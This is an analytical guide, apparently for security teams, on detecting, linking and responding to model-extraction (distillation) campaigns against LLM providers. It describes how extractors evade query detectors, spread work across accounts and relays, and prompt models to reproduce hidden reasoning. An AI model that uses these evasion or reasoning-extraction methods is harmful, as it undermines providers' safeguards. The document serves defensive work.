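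### What hiding costs the extractor

Evading detection harms the provider less if it also makes the attacker's copy of the model less accurate. Liu, Guo and Dong tested an attacker who chose queries that looked more like normal traffic. At the 5% level, detection fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, and at 10% or more it stayed at 100%. The copy's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the attacker lost about a third of the useful accuracy for a modest reduction in the risk of detection.

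Khilar found a larger loss from disguising queries when a small model was learning mathematics it could not already do. Campaigns that escaped all the detectors achieved at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. But when the student model already had most of the skill and only needed to learn the form of the answer, natural-looking queries worked as well as undisguised ones.

In the October benchmark, the undetectable SeqKD attack did not consistently produce a worse copy than QEDKS. With one pair of models, SeqKD's copy averaged 61.1% on six tests, against 59.1% for QEDKS. With another pair, SeqKD scored 57.6% and QEDKS 63.3%. Detection seems most useful for protecting abilities that competitors' models lack and that ordinary customers rarely ask about, because training on natural prompts does little to copy them.

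### How many alerts to expect

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows a day, or 15 million queries, and ten of the windows contain 10% extraction queries. Using the rates from the 14-pair study, and allowing 15 minutes to examine each alert:

| | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 9,990 × 0.3% ≈ 30 | 9,990 × 14.2% ≈ 1,400 |
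| True alerts | 10 × 93.7% ≈ 9 | 10 × 83.2% ≈ 8 |
| Share of alerts that are true | About 24% | About 0.6% |
| Analysts' time per day | About 10 hours | About 357 hours |

Mahalanobis distance detects more of the attacks at the 5% level, but at this scale it would produce too many alerts for anyone to read. In the tests on five pairs, lowering the MMD threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5% level from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 1.6%, which would mean about 160 false alerts a day.

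The estimate of 30 false alerts is optimistic for a general-purpose service. At the 11.6% false-positive rate that Khilar measured on real chats, MMD would produce about 1,160 false alerts and have no practical advantage over Mahalanobis distance. Before anyone acts on alerts, the SOC should run the detector silently for several weeks and count how many harmless windows it flags.

Requiring two alerts in a row from the same group of accounts could greatly reduce false alerts. If false alerts were independent, fewer than one harmless group in 10,000 would trigger two in a row by chance, and the detector would still catch about 88% of the attacks at the 10% level. In practice they are not independent, because a customer with an unusual but legitimate project will look unusual again in the next window. After checking such a customer once, the SOC can add it to a list and compare its later traffic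 with its own past traffic.

The example also assumes that the day's 1,500 extraction queries, out of 15 million queries in total, all fall in ten windows. If the provider formed windows by sampling traffic at random, the attack would make up about 0.01% of each window and the detector could not find it. Even the campaigns that made 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models would make up only 3.6% of this provider's traffic if they lasted 30 days. The provider therefore has to form windows from queries that might belong together, for example by grouping them by account, customer or shared payment details.

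### Who can run these detectors

Anyone who has the prompts can use this method, including a developer that sells access through its own API, a company that hosts its own model, and a company that offers customers a chatbot built on someone else's model. The insurer could run it on its customer chatbot's log, where questions are normally about insurance and 1,500 questions about organic chemistry would stand out. The insurer would be less likely to notice an extractor who wanted the chatbot's knowledge of insurance.

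When customers reach a model through a cloud platform, only the platform or the customer may be able to analyse the content of queries. Providers also have evidence other than query content. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), existing industry detection relies mainly on request metadata, links between IP addresses and other infrastructure signals.

The detector needs only each query's embedding, which it can calculate as the request arrives. The study's default embedding model represents each query as 384 numbers of 4 bytes each, so the embeddings for 15 million queries a day take up about 23 GB. Analysts will still want the text of a flagged window, because the alert covers 1,500 queries and does not identify the suspicious ones. They can start with the queries that are much more similar to the rest of the window than to the reference traffic.

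*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that a detector that pools all users' queries in one log could also reveal what other people have asked. If near-copies of a query lead to a block, for example, an outsider could send a guess and learn from the response whether someone else had sent something similar. A detector that counts similar pairs, like SEAT, is probably more exposed to this than MMD, where one query has little effect on a window of 1,500. Outsiders would also find it harder to observe the detector's results if a person reviewed alerts before any account lost access.

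## Linking extraction campaigns spread across many accounts

Query detectors work best on large batches from one source, so an extractor can weaken them by opening more accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged under 700 exchanges per account. A limit of 700 requests a month would miss the average account and flag a developer who sent 25 prompts a day. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together and judge them as one customer.

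### The February 2026 campaigns

Anthropic attributed the exchanges to three Chinese AI companies. These companies could not have bought access openly because Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewriting politically sensitive queries to suit censors | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
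| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents; tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax made nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%, so the overall average per account describes neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek well. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the models, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

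The DeepSeek case is the most useful to other providers because Anthropic describes what the accounts had in common. They seemed to be dividing the work to increase speed and avoid detection. Many of their prompts also had a recognisable form, giving Claude a finished answer and asking for the reasoning that might have led to it. For the two larger campaigns, Anthropic mentions metadata and infrastructure without saying which fields matched.

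Anthropic also gives an example prompt, similar to those it saw, in which the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

### Google, OpenAI and Alibaba

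Google and OpenAI published their own reports in the same month. Google did not name the actors behind the campaign of over 100,000 prompts, according to CNAS. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. OpenAI also saw extractors change their methods in response to new protections, so a rule that links one campaign's accounts may not work on the next campaign.

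Anthropic's later accusation was against Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures for that campaign. In September, Anthropic attributed many more exchanges to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story published by Internazionale.

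| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | About 860 in one day |

The two Alibaba periods overlap by five weeks, so their totals cannot simply be added, but the averages suggest two different tactics. An account making 26 requests a day looks like an ordinary user, and only its links to other accounts reveal it. A per-account limit could catch one making 860 a day, although a busy coding agent can make that many calls too. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical, so detection rules should not be modelled on either average.

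Anthropic has since estimated from early evidence that its new methods cut the data that extractors collect by 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The methods include controlling access to the model's reasoning and using classifiers to block attempts to extract it, so the estimate does not show how well account linking works by itself.

### The September 2026 advisory

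On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on extraction, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (AA26-251A). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

The agencies tell AI companies to monitor three things in particular:

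- The ratio of usage to subscription. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription produces 200 million output tokens. At the earlier illustrative price of $15 per million, those tokens would cost $3,000 through the API, or 15 times the subscription.
- New accounts that immediately run at their maximum. Most customers take some time to find uses for a model.
- Throughput on the scale of a large company, which is odd for an account that belongs to one person.

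The first and third fit another of the agencies' findings, that the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A shared subscription is also likely to be used from many addresses and at all hours. Those signs are weaker on their own, because a traveller changes address and an AI agent can work all night.

These checks look at one account at a time, so they work best on accounts that extractors use to the limit. An extractor can defeat them by buying more accounts and using each one less. The agencies also describe extraction software that automatically switches to another route to a model when a provider blocks one, and this switching could help the provider link accounts. If the same prompts stop in one account and resume minutes later in a second, the provider has good evidence that one operator controls both.

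### Joining accounts step by step

A provider can link accounts with an ordinary database and a scoring rule:

1. Take every account active in the past 30 days, including those since closed. A closed account may share a card or device with its replacement.
2. For each account, record a fingerprint of the payment card, a device fingerprint (a set of browser and hardware details that tends to identify one machine), the network addresses, the times of sign-up and use, and a hash of any repeated prompt template.
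3. For each card, device, address and so on, list the accounts that have it. Only accounts on the same list need comparing.
4. Give each shared value a weight, with rare values counting for more than common ones.
5. Add up the weights for each pair of accounts and join the pairs that pass a threshold.
6. Treat each connected group as a cluster and examine its combined activity.

Starting and stopping within the same second on hundreds of occasions suggests that two accounts are linked, because few pairs do this. Being active at the same hour is weaker evidence, since thousands of accounts are active at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday.

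*Free trial abuse*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists similar signals, along with disposable email addresses and bursts of sign-ups from one network. Stripe says that no single signal proves abuse. Anthropic found that extractors most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so accounts in those programmes are a sensible place to start.

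One simple weight is the logarithm of how rare a value is. If N is the number of accounts and n is the number that share the value:

weight = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

With 100,000 accounts, an address that 100 of them share has a weight of 3, because an unrelated account would have about a one in a thousand chance of sharing it. An address that 50,000 accounts share, such as the exit address of a very popular privacy service, has a weight of 0.3. Adding two weights is the same as multiplying the two chances, which is correct only if the coincidences are independent.

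### A false link through a shared office

Suppose accounts A, B, C and D belong to one extractor, and E and F belong to two employees of an architecture firm. The person who runs account D rents a desk in the firm's building, where 40 accounts share one internet address. The provider has 100,000 accounts and uses a threshold of 7.

| Pair | What they share | Weight | Joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A card used by 3 accounts (4.5); a prompt template used by 200 (2.7) | 7.2 | Yes |
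| B and C | The same card and template | 7.2 | Yes |
| C and D | A device used by 2 accounts (4.7); the same template | 7.4 | Yes |
| D and E | The building's address, used by 40 accounts | 3.4 | No |
| E and F | The building's address; a company card used by 2 accounts (4.7) | 8.1 | Yes |

The weights separate the extractor from the architects. Without them, a rule that joined accounts with any shared card, device or address would put A, B, C and everyone in the building into one cluster of 43 accounts. The SOC might then close both account A and account E, even though only a chain of other accounts links them.

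The choice of threshold still matters. There are about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 accounts. If unrelated pairs had a one in ten million chance of reaching 7, about 500 would reach it. Raising the threshold to 8 would reduce that to about 50, but it would also remove every link in the extractor's cluster and leave the two architects as the only pair in the table.

E and F score highest because their links are not independent. They share an address and a card because they have the same employer. If the firm also gives its staff a standard prompt for describing building plans, they will share a template too. The provider can reduce this problem by counting all links from one known employer as a single link. It should also check whether only one link joins two halves of a large cluster, and review that link before treating the halves as one customer.

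The same method works on a smaller scale for a company with a public chatbot. If the chatbot needs no sign-up, the company has no payment cards or email addresses to compare, so it has to rely on devices, IP addresses, timing and prompts.

### Judging a cluster

Accounts E and F belong to one customer, so the link between them is correct, but it is not evidence of extraction. The provider has to decide whether extraction is taking place from the cluster's activity.

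Combining the accounts' queries makes content tests more useful. The query-distribution detector described earlier needs about 1,500 queries to find diluted attacks, and three accounts with the February average of 670 queries each would supply them.

The total volume across accounts can also indicate coordination. If 100 independent customers each average 22 requests a day with a standard deviation of 22, their daily total should average 2,200 with a standard deviation of about 220. If the total instead stays between 2,180 and 2,220 for weeks while the volumes of individual accounts rise and fall, one program is probably dividing the work among them.

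Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many ordinary customers also try new models on the first day, so a simultaneous switch by several accounts is more suspicious if they keep sending the same prompt template afterwards.

Automated software tests can look much like extraction because they send many similar prompts on a schedule, perhaps from several accounts. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a German news article, describes a possible false positive of this kind. In an anonymous Hacker News post on 24 November 2026, the poster claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trains no models, and that the tests it runs whenever it changes its AI settings may have triggered the accusation.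 The case is unproven because the poster did not publish Anthropic's message and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November.

Analysts can look for exact repeats to tell software testing from extraction. A company that tests its software usually sends the same questions each time to compare the answers, while an extractor gains more from new questions. Repetition isn't conclusive, since some extractors collect several answers to each question and keep the best. The analyst should also ask what the customer's product does and whether the tests match it.

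### What happens when the cluster is a relay service

Extractors often buy access through relay services, so linking accounts may lead investigators to a reseller with thousands of unrelated customers. Anthropic calls the resellers' account networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Pooling all of a relay's traffic can hide the extractor again. Suppose a relay has 20,000 accounts that make 670 requests each, or 13.4 million in total. A campaign the size of DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges, would make up about 1% of that, too little to trigger the query detector. The provider should divide the relay's traffic by prompt template, subject and timing before testing it.

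A relay account may also carry several customers' prompts, which makes the account a poor unit of analysis. If one account sends requests for a Spanish translation, a grade for a mathematics proof and a bug fix within the same minute, it probably has more than one user. The SOC can instead group requests by template and then see which accounts sent them.

The grey market is large, but estimates of its size differ. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline but over 10,800 in its summary. CNAS describes a mature trade with its own software, rented servers and shopfronts. Two open-source programs, One-API and New-API, manage keys and billing and distribute requests. Many of the servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore. Sellers advertise on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, where the leading reseller of Claude access has recorded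 over 50,000 transactions.

The relay CloseAI lists "ban cost" among its business expenses, so closing accounts one at a time may not deter it. Most of its customers may just want a coding assistant that the provider does not sell in their country. They are breaking the provider's rules, but a cluster of their accounts is not evidence of extraction.

### What each company can match

The records needed to link accounts are spread among several kinds of company. CNAS sets out who holds these records and how much reason each company has to examine them.

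| Company | Records it can match | What it misses | Reason to look for extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, accounts, addresses and behaviour on its own API | Most use of its models through clouds; use of rivals' models | Strong, because its business depends on having better models |
| Cloud platform | The same kinds of record for the models it hosts | Requests to other hosts; contracts may also limit how it uses customers' data | Weaker, because it can sell many developers' models |
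| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The customer's account and the requests it sent to each host | Customers who use other routes | Weak, because it earns money by handling more requests |
| Routing software that the extractor runs, such as LiteLLM | Everything that passes through it | Not applicable | None, because the extractor controls the records |
| Transfer station | Sometimes prompts, identities and addresses; little if it only sells keys | Depends on its role | None, because it sells concealment |

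A commercial routing service has what CNAS calls bridging data, the records that connect one customer to requests at several hosts. If an extractor used the service to divide its prompts among three developers, the service could tell that they all came from one customer. CNAS notes that the service has no obligation to share those records. OpenRouter lets customers limit their requests to models whose makers permit distillation, but an extractor can leave that setting off.

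A developer that finds a template on its own API may be unable to search a cloud provider's records for it. The provider could search them, but CNAS reports that responsibility is often unclear and that the relevant records may be split between security, abuse and sales teams. Contracts between developers and cloud providers could specify who searches, which fields they use and how quickly they report a match.

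### Sharing signals within the law

Providers can find an extraction campaign spread across several of them without sharing prompts. Suppose three providers each review any prompt template that appears in at least 100 accounts. An extractor who uses one template in 40 accounts at each provider stays below all three thresholds. If the providers compare template hashes and account counts, they will see that the template appears in 120 accounts.

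The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members share some information about extraction. In June 2026, CNAS proposed that the Forum run a faster exchange, modelled on a database that technology companies use to recognise copies of terrorist material by their hashes. xAI was not a member of the Forum at the time. CNAS also wants the Forum to admit American routing services for the exchange, which would add the records that connect customers across hosts.

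Members would need to agree on how to separate the fixed part of a template from the rest, because only the fixed part is worth hashing, as in a single company's log. Privacy is harder to protect between companies than within one, because members could compare keyed hashes only if they shared a key, and any of them could then test guesses about what another member's customers had asked.

CNAS identifies two legal obstacles in the United States. The first is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. But extraction involves the abuse of a paid service rather than malware or a break-in,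 so those rules do not clearly cover it.

The second is the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is legally unclear whether this covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS recommends official guidance clarifying that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts, while leaving out personal details of legitimate users.

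The September advisory also tells companies to compare activity across developers, clouds and routing services, but it cannot change either law. Until the legal position is clearer, a SOC should agree with its lawyers on a short list of fields it can share quickly, without having to ask for approval during a campaign.

Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. If a provider wrongly labels the architects' company card as an extractor's, other providers might close the firm's accounts too. Each shared signal should have an expiry date, a confidence level and a contact who can withdraw it. A provider that receives one should treat it as a reason to check its own records, because it does not know the evidence behind the original decision.

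### Disputes over the evidence

Much of the public evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold those competitors back. It describes the metadata behind its conclusions but publishes none of it, so outsiders cannot check the links. After the White House made a similar charge in April 2026, China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the September figures.

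The advisory's lists of models have problems too. The American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They cannot have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers is not necessarily unauthorised.

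Some evidence also supports the companies. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article (许, 2026), reports Anthropic's claim that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing extractors' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. If Anthropic had wanted only a political argument, it could have made the accusation without turning those customers away. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. Large campaigns probably took place, but outsiders have little basis for judging the exact totals or every attribution.

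Distillation is also a common and often legitimate technique, so evidence of who controls the accounts does not show what the accounts are used for. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code for its software development. A request traced to a MiniMax engineer could therefore be part of an extraction campaign or an attempt to fix a bug.

A SOC can avoid some of these disputes by recording each conclusion separately. Shared cards and synchronised timing may show that one operator controls 300 accounts. Repeated requests for worked reasoning may show that the operator is collecting training data. Naming the company behind the campaign requires further evidence, and proving that the company trained a model on the answers is harder still. The provider can enforce its own terms after the first two conclusions, without deciding whether the operator works for Alibaba.

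## Responding to an alert

A stolen key can cost a company thousands of dollars a minute, so the SOC has to respond quickly. Suspected extraction is less urgent, and the account may belong to a paying customer who has broken no rules, so the provider should investigate before acting.

### The order of work for a stolen key

1. Confirm the theft with the key's owner. The analyst phones, because a thief may be reading the owner's email, and asks whether the owner made the calls and which programs use the key. If nobody answers within five minutes, the analyst moves on.
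2. Preserve the logs. The SOC turns off automatic deletion and starts copying the audit, invocation and gateway logs to an account that the stolen credential can't reach. The copying can finish later.
3. Revoke the key, along with any sessions and further keys that the thief obtained with it.
4. Find out how the key leaked.
5. Check the other Regions and models for the same thief.
6. Dispute the bill.

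The third step requires more than disabling the original key. On AWS, temporary credentials that the thief has already obtained keep working after the key is disabled, for up to 36 hours in some cases. To block these credentials, the SOC can attach a deny-all policy to the user or role. If a production application shares the role, the policy can deny only sessions that began before a chosen time, and the application then starts a new session. The SOC should also list every user, role and key created since the first suspicious call. In the FOTC case, the thieves created 28 keys and waited twelve days before using them.

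The insurer's 2 a.m. incident shows why the order of the response steps matters. The first alerts arrived at minute 20, and heavy use began at minute 24, costing about $2,080 a minute. Suppose the phone call takes five minutes, starting the log copy takes three, and revoking everything takes four.

| What the SOC does | Heavy use ends | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the order above | Minute 32 | About $17,000 |
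| Spends an hour looking for the leak first | Minute 92 | About $141,000 |
| Follows the order but misses the thief's second key until 8 a.m. | Minute 360 | About $700,000 |
| Revokes everything at once, without asking anyone | Minute 24 | Almost nothing |

The action in the last row is the least disruptive because the publicly exposed key was a developer's personal key, which no production service should have used. If the claims service had relied on it, revoking it would also have stopped claims processing. A company can list in advance the keys that the SOC may revoke without asking. The SOC then needs to phone only about keys that important services depend on.

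If the company revokes a stolen key before securing the logs, the thief may use another key to delete them. CloudTrail's built-in 90-day history would survive, but the invocation log, which contains the prompts, is kept in the company's own storage, where the thief could delete it. If the company issues a replacement key before finding the leak, the thief may take the new key from the same place.

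The key must have leaked before the first unfamiliar call, so the time of that call narrows the search for the leak. The analyst can search EDR records for programs that read the key file, and search code repositories, including their history, where a key remains after it is deleted from the current version. Any other keys in the same file need replacing too, even if they belong to a different provider.

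The check of other Regions should cover bedrock-mantle events, new model subscriptions and reserved capacity. Reserved capacity incurs hourly charges even when unused, so the charges continue after the key stops working.

The company should open a billing dispute on the same day, but it may not know the full amount for several days because charges arrive late. If the bill for the day of the theft is $16,840 and the claims service normally costs $200 a day, the disputed amount is $16,640. Providers don't have to refund this amount, and they will probably want proof that the account is secure before they consider a refund.

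An alert about the claims analyst's copy of Ollama is less urgent. Before anyone removes Ollama, the SOC should find out which customers' files the model processed, because the chat history on the laptop may be the only record.

### The order of work for suspected extraction

The provider should preserve the logs first here too, because an extractor who receives a warning may change accounts. It should then rule out three legitimate explanations:

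- Evaluation. A customer that tests its own product should be able to show a test plan, and the bursts of queries should match its software releases.
- Bulk processing. If the insurer summarised 200,000 old claims, it would send one template 200,000 times, but each prompt would contain a different claim. Prompts that contain no material of the customer's own are harder to explain this way.
- Licensed distillation. The sales team may have agreed to it in a contract that the SOC has never seen, or the model's licence may allow it.

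If the records don't settle the matter, the provider can ask the customer, but should set a realistic deadline. The anonymous poster who described an accusation by Anthropic reported having 24 hours to answer, a deadline that a small company could miss over a weekend.

If the suspicion remains, the provider can choose among four responses.

| Response | Effect on an extractor | Effect on a wrongly suspected customer |
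|---|---|---|
| Slowing | At 5,000 requests a day instead of 100,000, a million answers take 200 days instead of 10 | Work slows down, and the customer can complain |
| Identity check | Each account needs convincing company documents | Paperwork and some delay |
| Suspension | The account stops, though a relay may soon replace it | Loss of service, with a chance to appeal |
| Altered answers | Collects worse training data, unless it notices | Worse answers, with no sign that anything is wrong |

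Slowing an account's requests is a sensible first response because it limits the damage while the provider investigates and is easy to undo. The limit should apply to all linked accounts together, or the extractor will spread the requests across them. It is better to suspend accounts only after a person has reviewed the evidence.

### The proposal to alter answers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers take three immediate actions, one of which is to "subtly alter responses" so that extraction is less useful to the attacker. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies intend this for "high-confidence" malicious requests and that the provider would not tell the user.

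Secrecy is useful because extractors who are blocked know at once that they need another account, and the agencies describe software that switches routes automatically. Extractors who instead receive plausible but inferior answers may keep paying for them and training on them for weeks.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises the main objection to altering answers, which is that every false positive gives worse answers to an ordinary customer, who cannot know it and so, unlike a suspended customer, cannot appeal. If the insurer were flagged by mistake, it might pay the wrong amount on a claim. According to The Next Web, the advisory also suggests informing legitimate researchers, but the provider can only inform the ones it recognises.

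How many customers this would harm depends on what counts as high confidence. The advisory's summary refers only to "suspected" attempts. In the earlier example of query detection, only about a quarter of the flagged traffic windows contained any extraction, so a provider that altered the answers in every flagged window would mostly harm innocent customers.

Extractors are also better placed than honest customers to notice the change. The agencies report that extractors run quality checks to detect countermeasures. If a provider makes 5% of answers wrong and an extractor sends 100 questions that the model normally answers correctly, the chance that all 100 answers are still right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Honest customers usually can't run this check because they don't already know the answers to their questions.

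### Whether altered answers work

Altering answers does not reliably spoil the extractor's copy, which weakens the case for doing it. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DistillGuard* by collecting one model's answers to 10,000 prompts, altering them in nine ways and training a smaller "student" model on each version. The table shows the strongest setting of each method. The last column gives the accuracy a customer would get from the altered answers; three of its figures are calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

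| Treatment of the answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Maths accuracy for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Reworded as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the customer's maths score by 18 percentage points and the student model's by about one. The five milder settings left the student's maths score between 63.4% and 67.4%. Only removing the reasoning lowered the student's maths score substantially, and it did not protect coding ability from being copied.

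The result for removed reasoning is hard to interpret. Deleting the reasoning from a finished solution should not change the final answer, yet the customer's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure may have lost or damaged many answers, in which case the student did badly partly because it trained on wrong ones. A service that lets its model reason in private and then shows only the answer would not necessarily lose accuracy.

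The experiment used one pair of models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, and an extractor who trained on every answer without checking whether it was correct. A more careful extractor could discard wrong answers, so these defences might do even worse in practice. On the other hand, the student was already a capable model and probably began with some of the coding skill it showed under every defence. The ten experiments don't include its scores before training.

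The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which also tested query detectors, compared three more sophisticated methods. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the model towards words that should make a student trained on them perform worse. DOGe retrains the last part of the model so that its answers are less useful for training a student. Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before release. The table shows how each method changed the average score of students trained on 1,000 answers.

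| Extraction method | Score with unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (fixed pool of prompts) | 57.6% | −0.8 points | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS (generated queries) | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA (trains the student to prefer the original model's answers to its own) | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Most of these changes are smaller than one point, and without error margins they could be due to chance. The largest, 3.5 points, came from using ADS against QEDKS, whose queries the best detectors already caught. Against SeqKD, which largely escaped detection, the best method achieved a reduction of about one point. Altering answers therefore helped least where detection was also weakest. The evidence so far is too weak to justify secretly degrading answers for customers who may be innocent.

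### Defences that don't need a suspect

A provider can avoid the objection by using a defence that treats all customers alike. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose one that changes the random numbers behind an answer instead of the answer's quality. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two accounts that ask the same question get different answers. Under this method, the provider does the following:

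1. It assigns each query to one of thousands of subject groups, using an embedding.
2. It counts how many queries the account has sent in that group.
3. It calculates a secret starting number, called a seed, from the group and the count.
4. It uses the seed to generate the answer.

Each account gets a new seed for every query, so its answers vary as usual. But one account's fifth query on a subject gets the same seed as any other account's fifth query on that subject, so an extractor with 50 accounts collects many near-duplicates. In the simplest case, where every account asks for the same thing, 50 accounts yield no more distinct answers than one. The theoretical limit on the student model's error is then about seven times (the square root of 50) as high as with independent answers.

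Diao and colleagues tested the method on students that learned mathematics or coding from a large Qwen model.

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on linked answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K maths, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
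| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval coding, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

(The paper's text gives larger losses for GSM8K than its own table, which is the source of the figures here.)

These losses are much larger than those in the October benchmark, but the students still kept more than half of what they would have gained. The test also favoured the defence, because the simulated extractor asked each question in ten different wordings. An extractor that asked ten times as many different questions would probably collect fewer near-duplicates, and Diao and colleagues accept that the method may weaken as queries cover more subjects. An extractor could also send all similar questions from one account, but that account would then be busier and easier to notice.

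The method would reduce the variety of answers for some honest users, such as a university that runs a large evaluation from many accounts. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer such users a separate, approved route without the shared seeds. Unlike secretly altering answers, the method doesn't make any single answer worse.

Another option is to withhold the model's reasoning from everyone, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a prime target for extractors. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning and that extractors now obtain 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This matches the 90% to 99% reduction in harvested data that Anthropic announced, so the announced figure may measure mainly reasoning tokens and not ordinary answers, which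 extractors can still collect.

Hidden reasoning can also leak. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking encryption or entering a database. The Next Web describes a related trick from the advisory, in which the extractor asks a model that has just answered to describe how it might have reached its answer. A SOC that protects hidden reasoning should therefore also search for such prompts.

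### Proving extraction afterwards

A provider may later suspect that a competitor's new model is a copy of its own. It can try to prepare for this by marking its answers in advance, using a secret key to favour certain words slightly. A model trained on those answers may inherit this preference, which the provider can then test for statistically.

Liu and colleagues tested three such methods and found none reliable. ADFP gave no useful signal with any of the three extraction methods, and GINSEW's scores were practically zero throughout. The third, Radioactivity, produces a p-value, which is the probability of a signal at least this strong if there were no mark, so a small p-value should be strong evidence.

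| Extraction method | p-value, student trained on unmarked answers | p-value, student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The QEDKS row is the most worrying. Taken at face value, both p-values mean that a result this strong would occur by chance about 1 time in 40 million, but one student was not trained on any marked answers. That student was still a copy, so an accusation would have been correct by luck. The mark did not cause that student's result, and an innocent developer's model could perhaps produce a similar one. A provider should not rely on such a test unless it has also run it on many models known to be unrelated.

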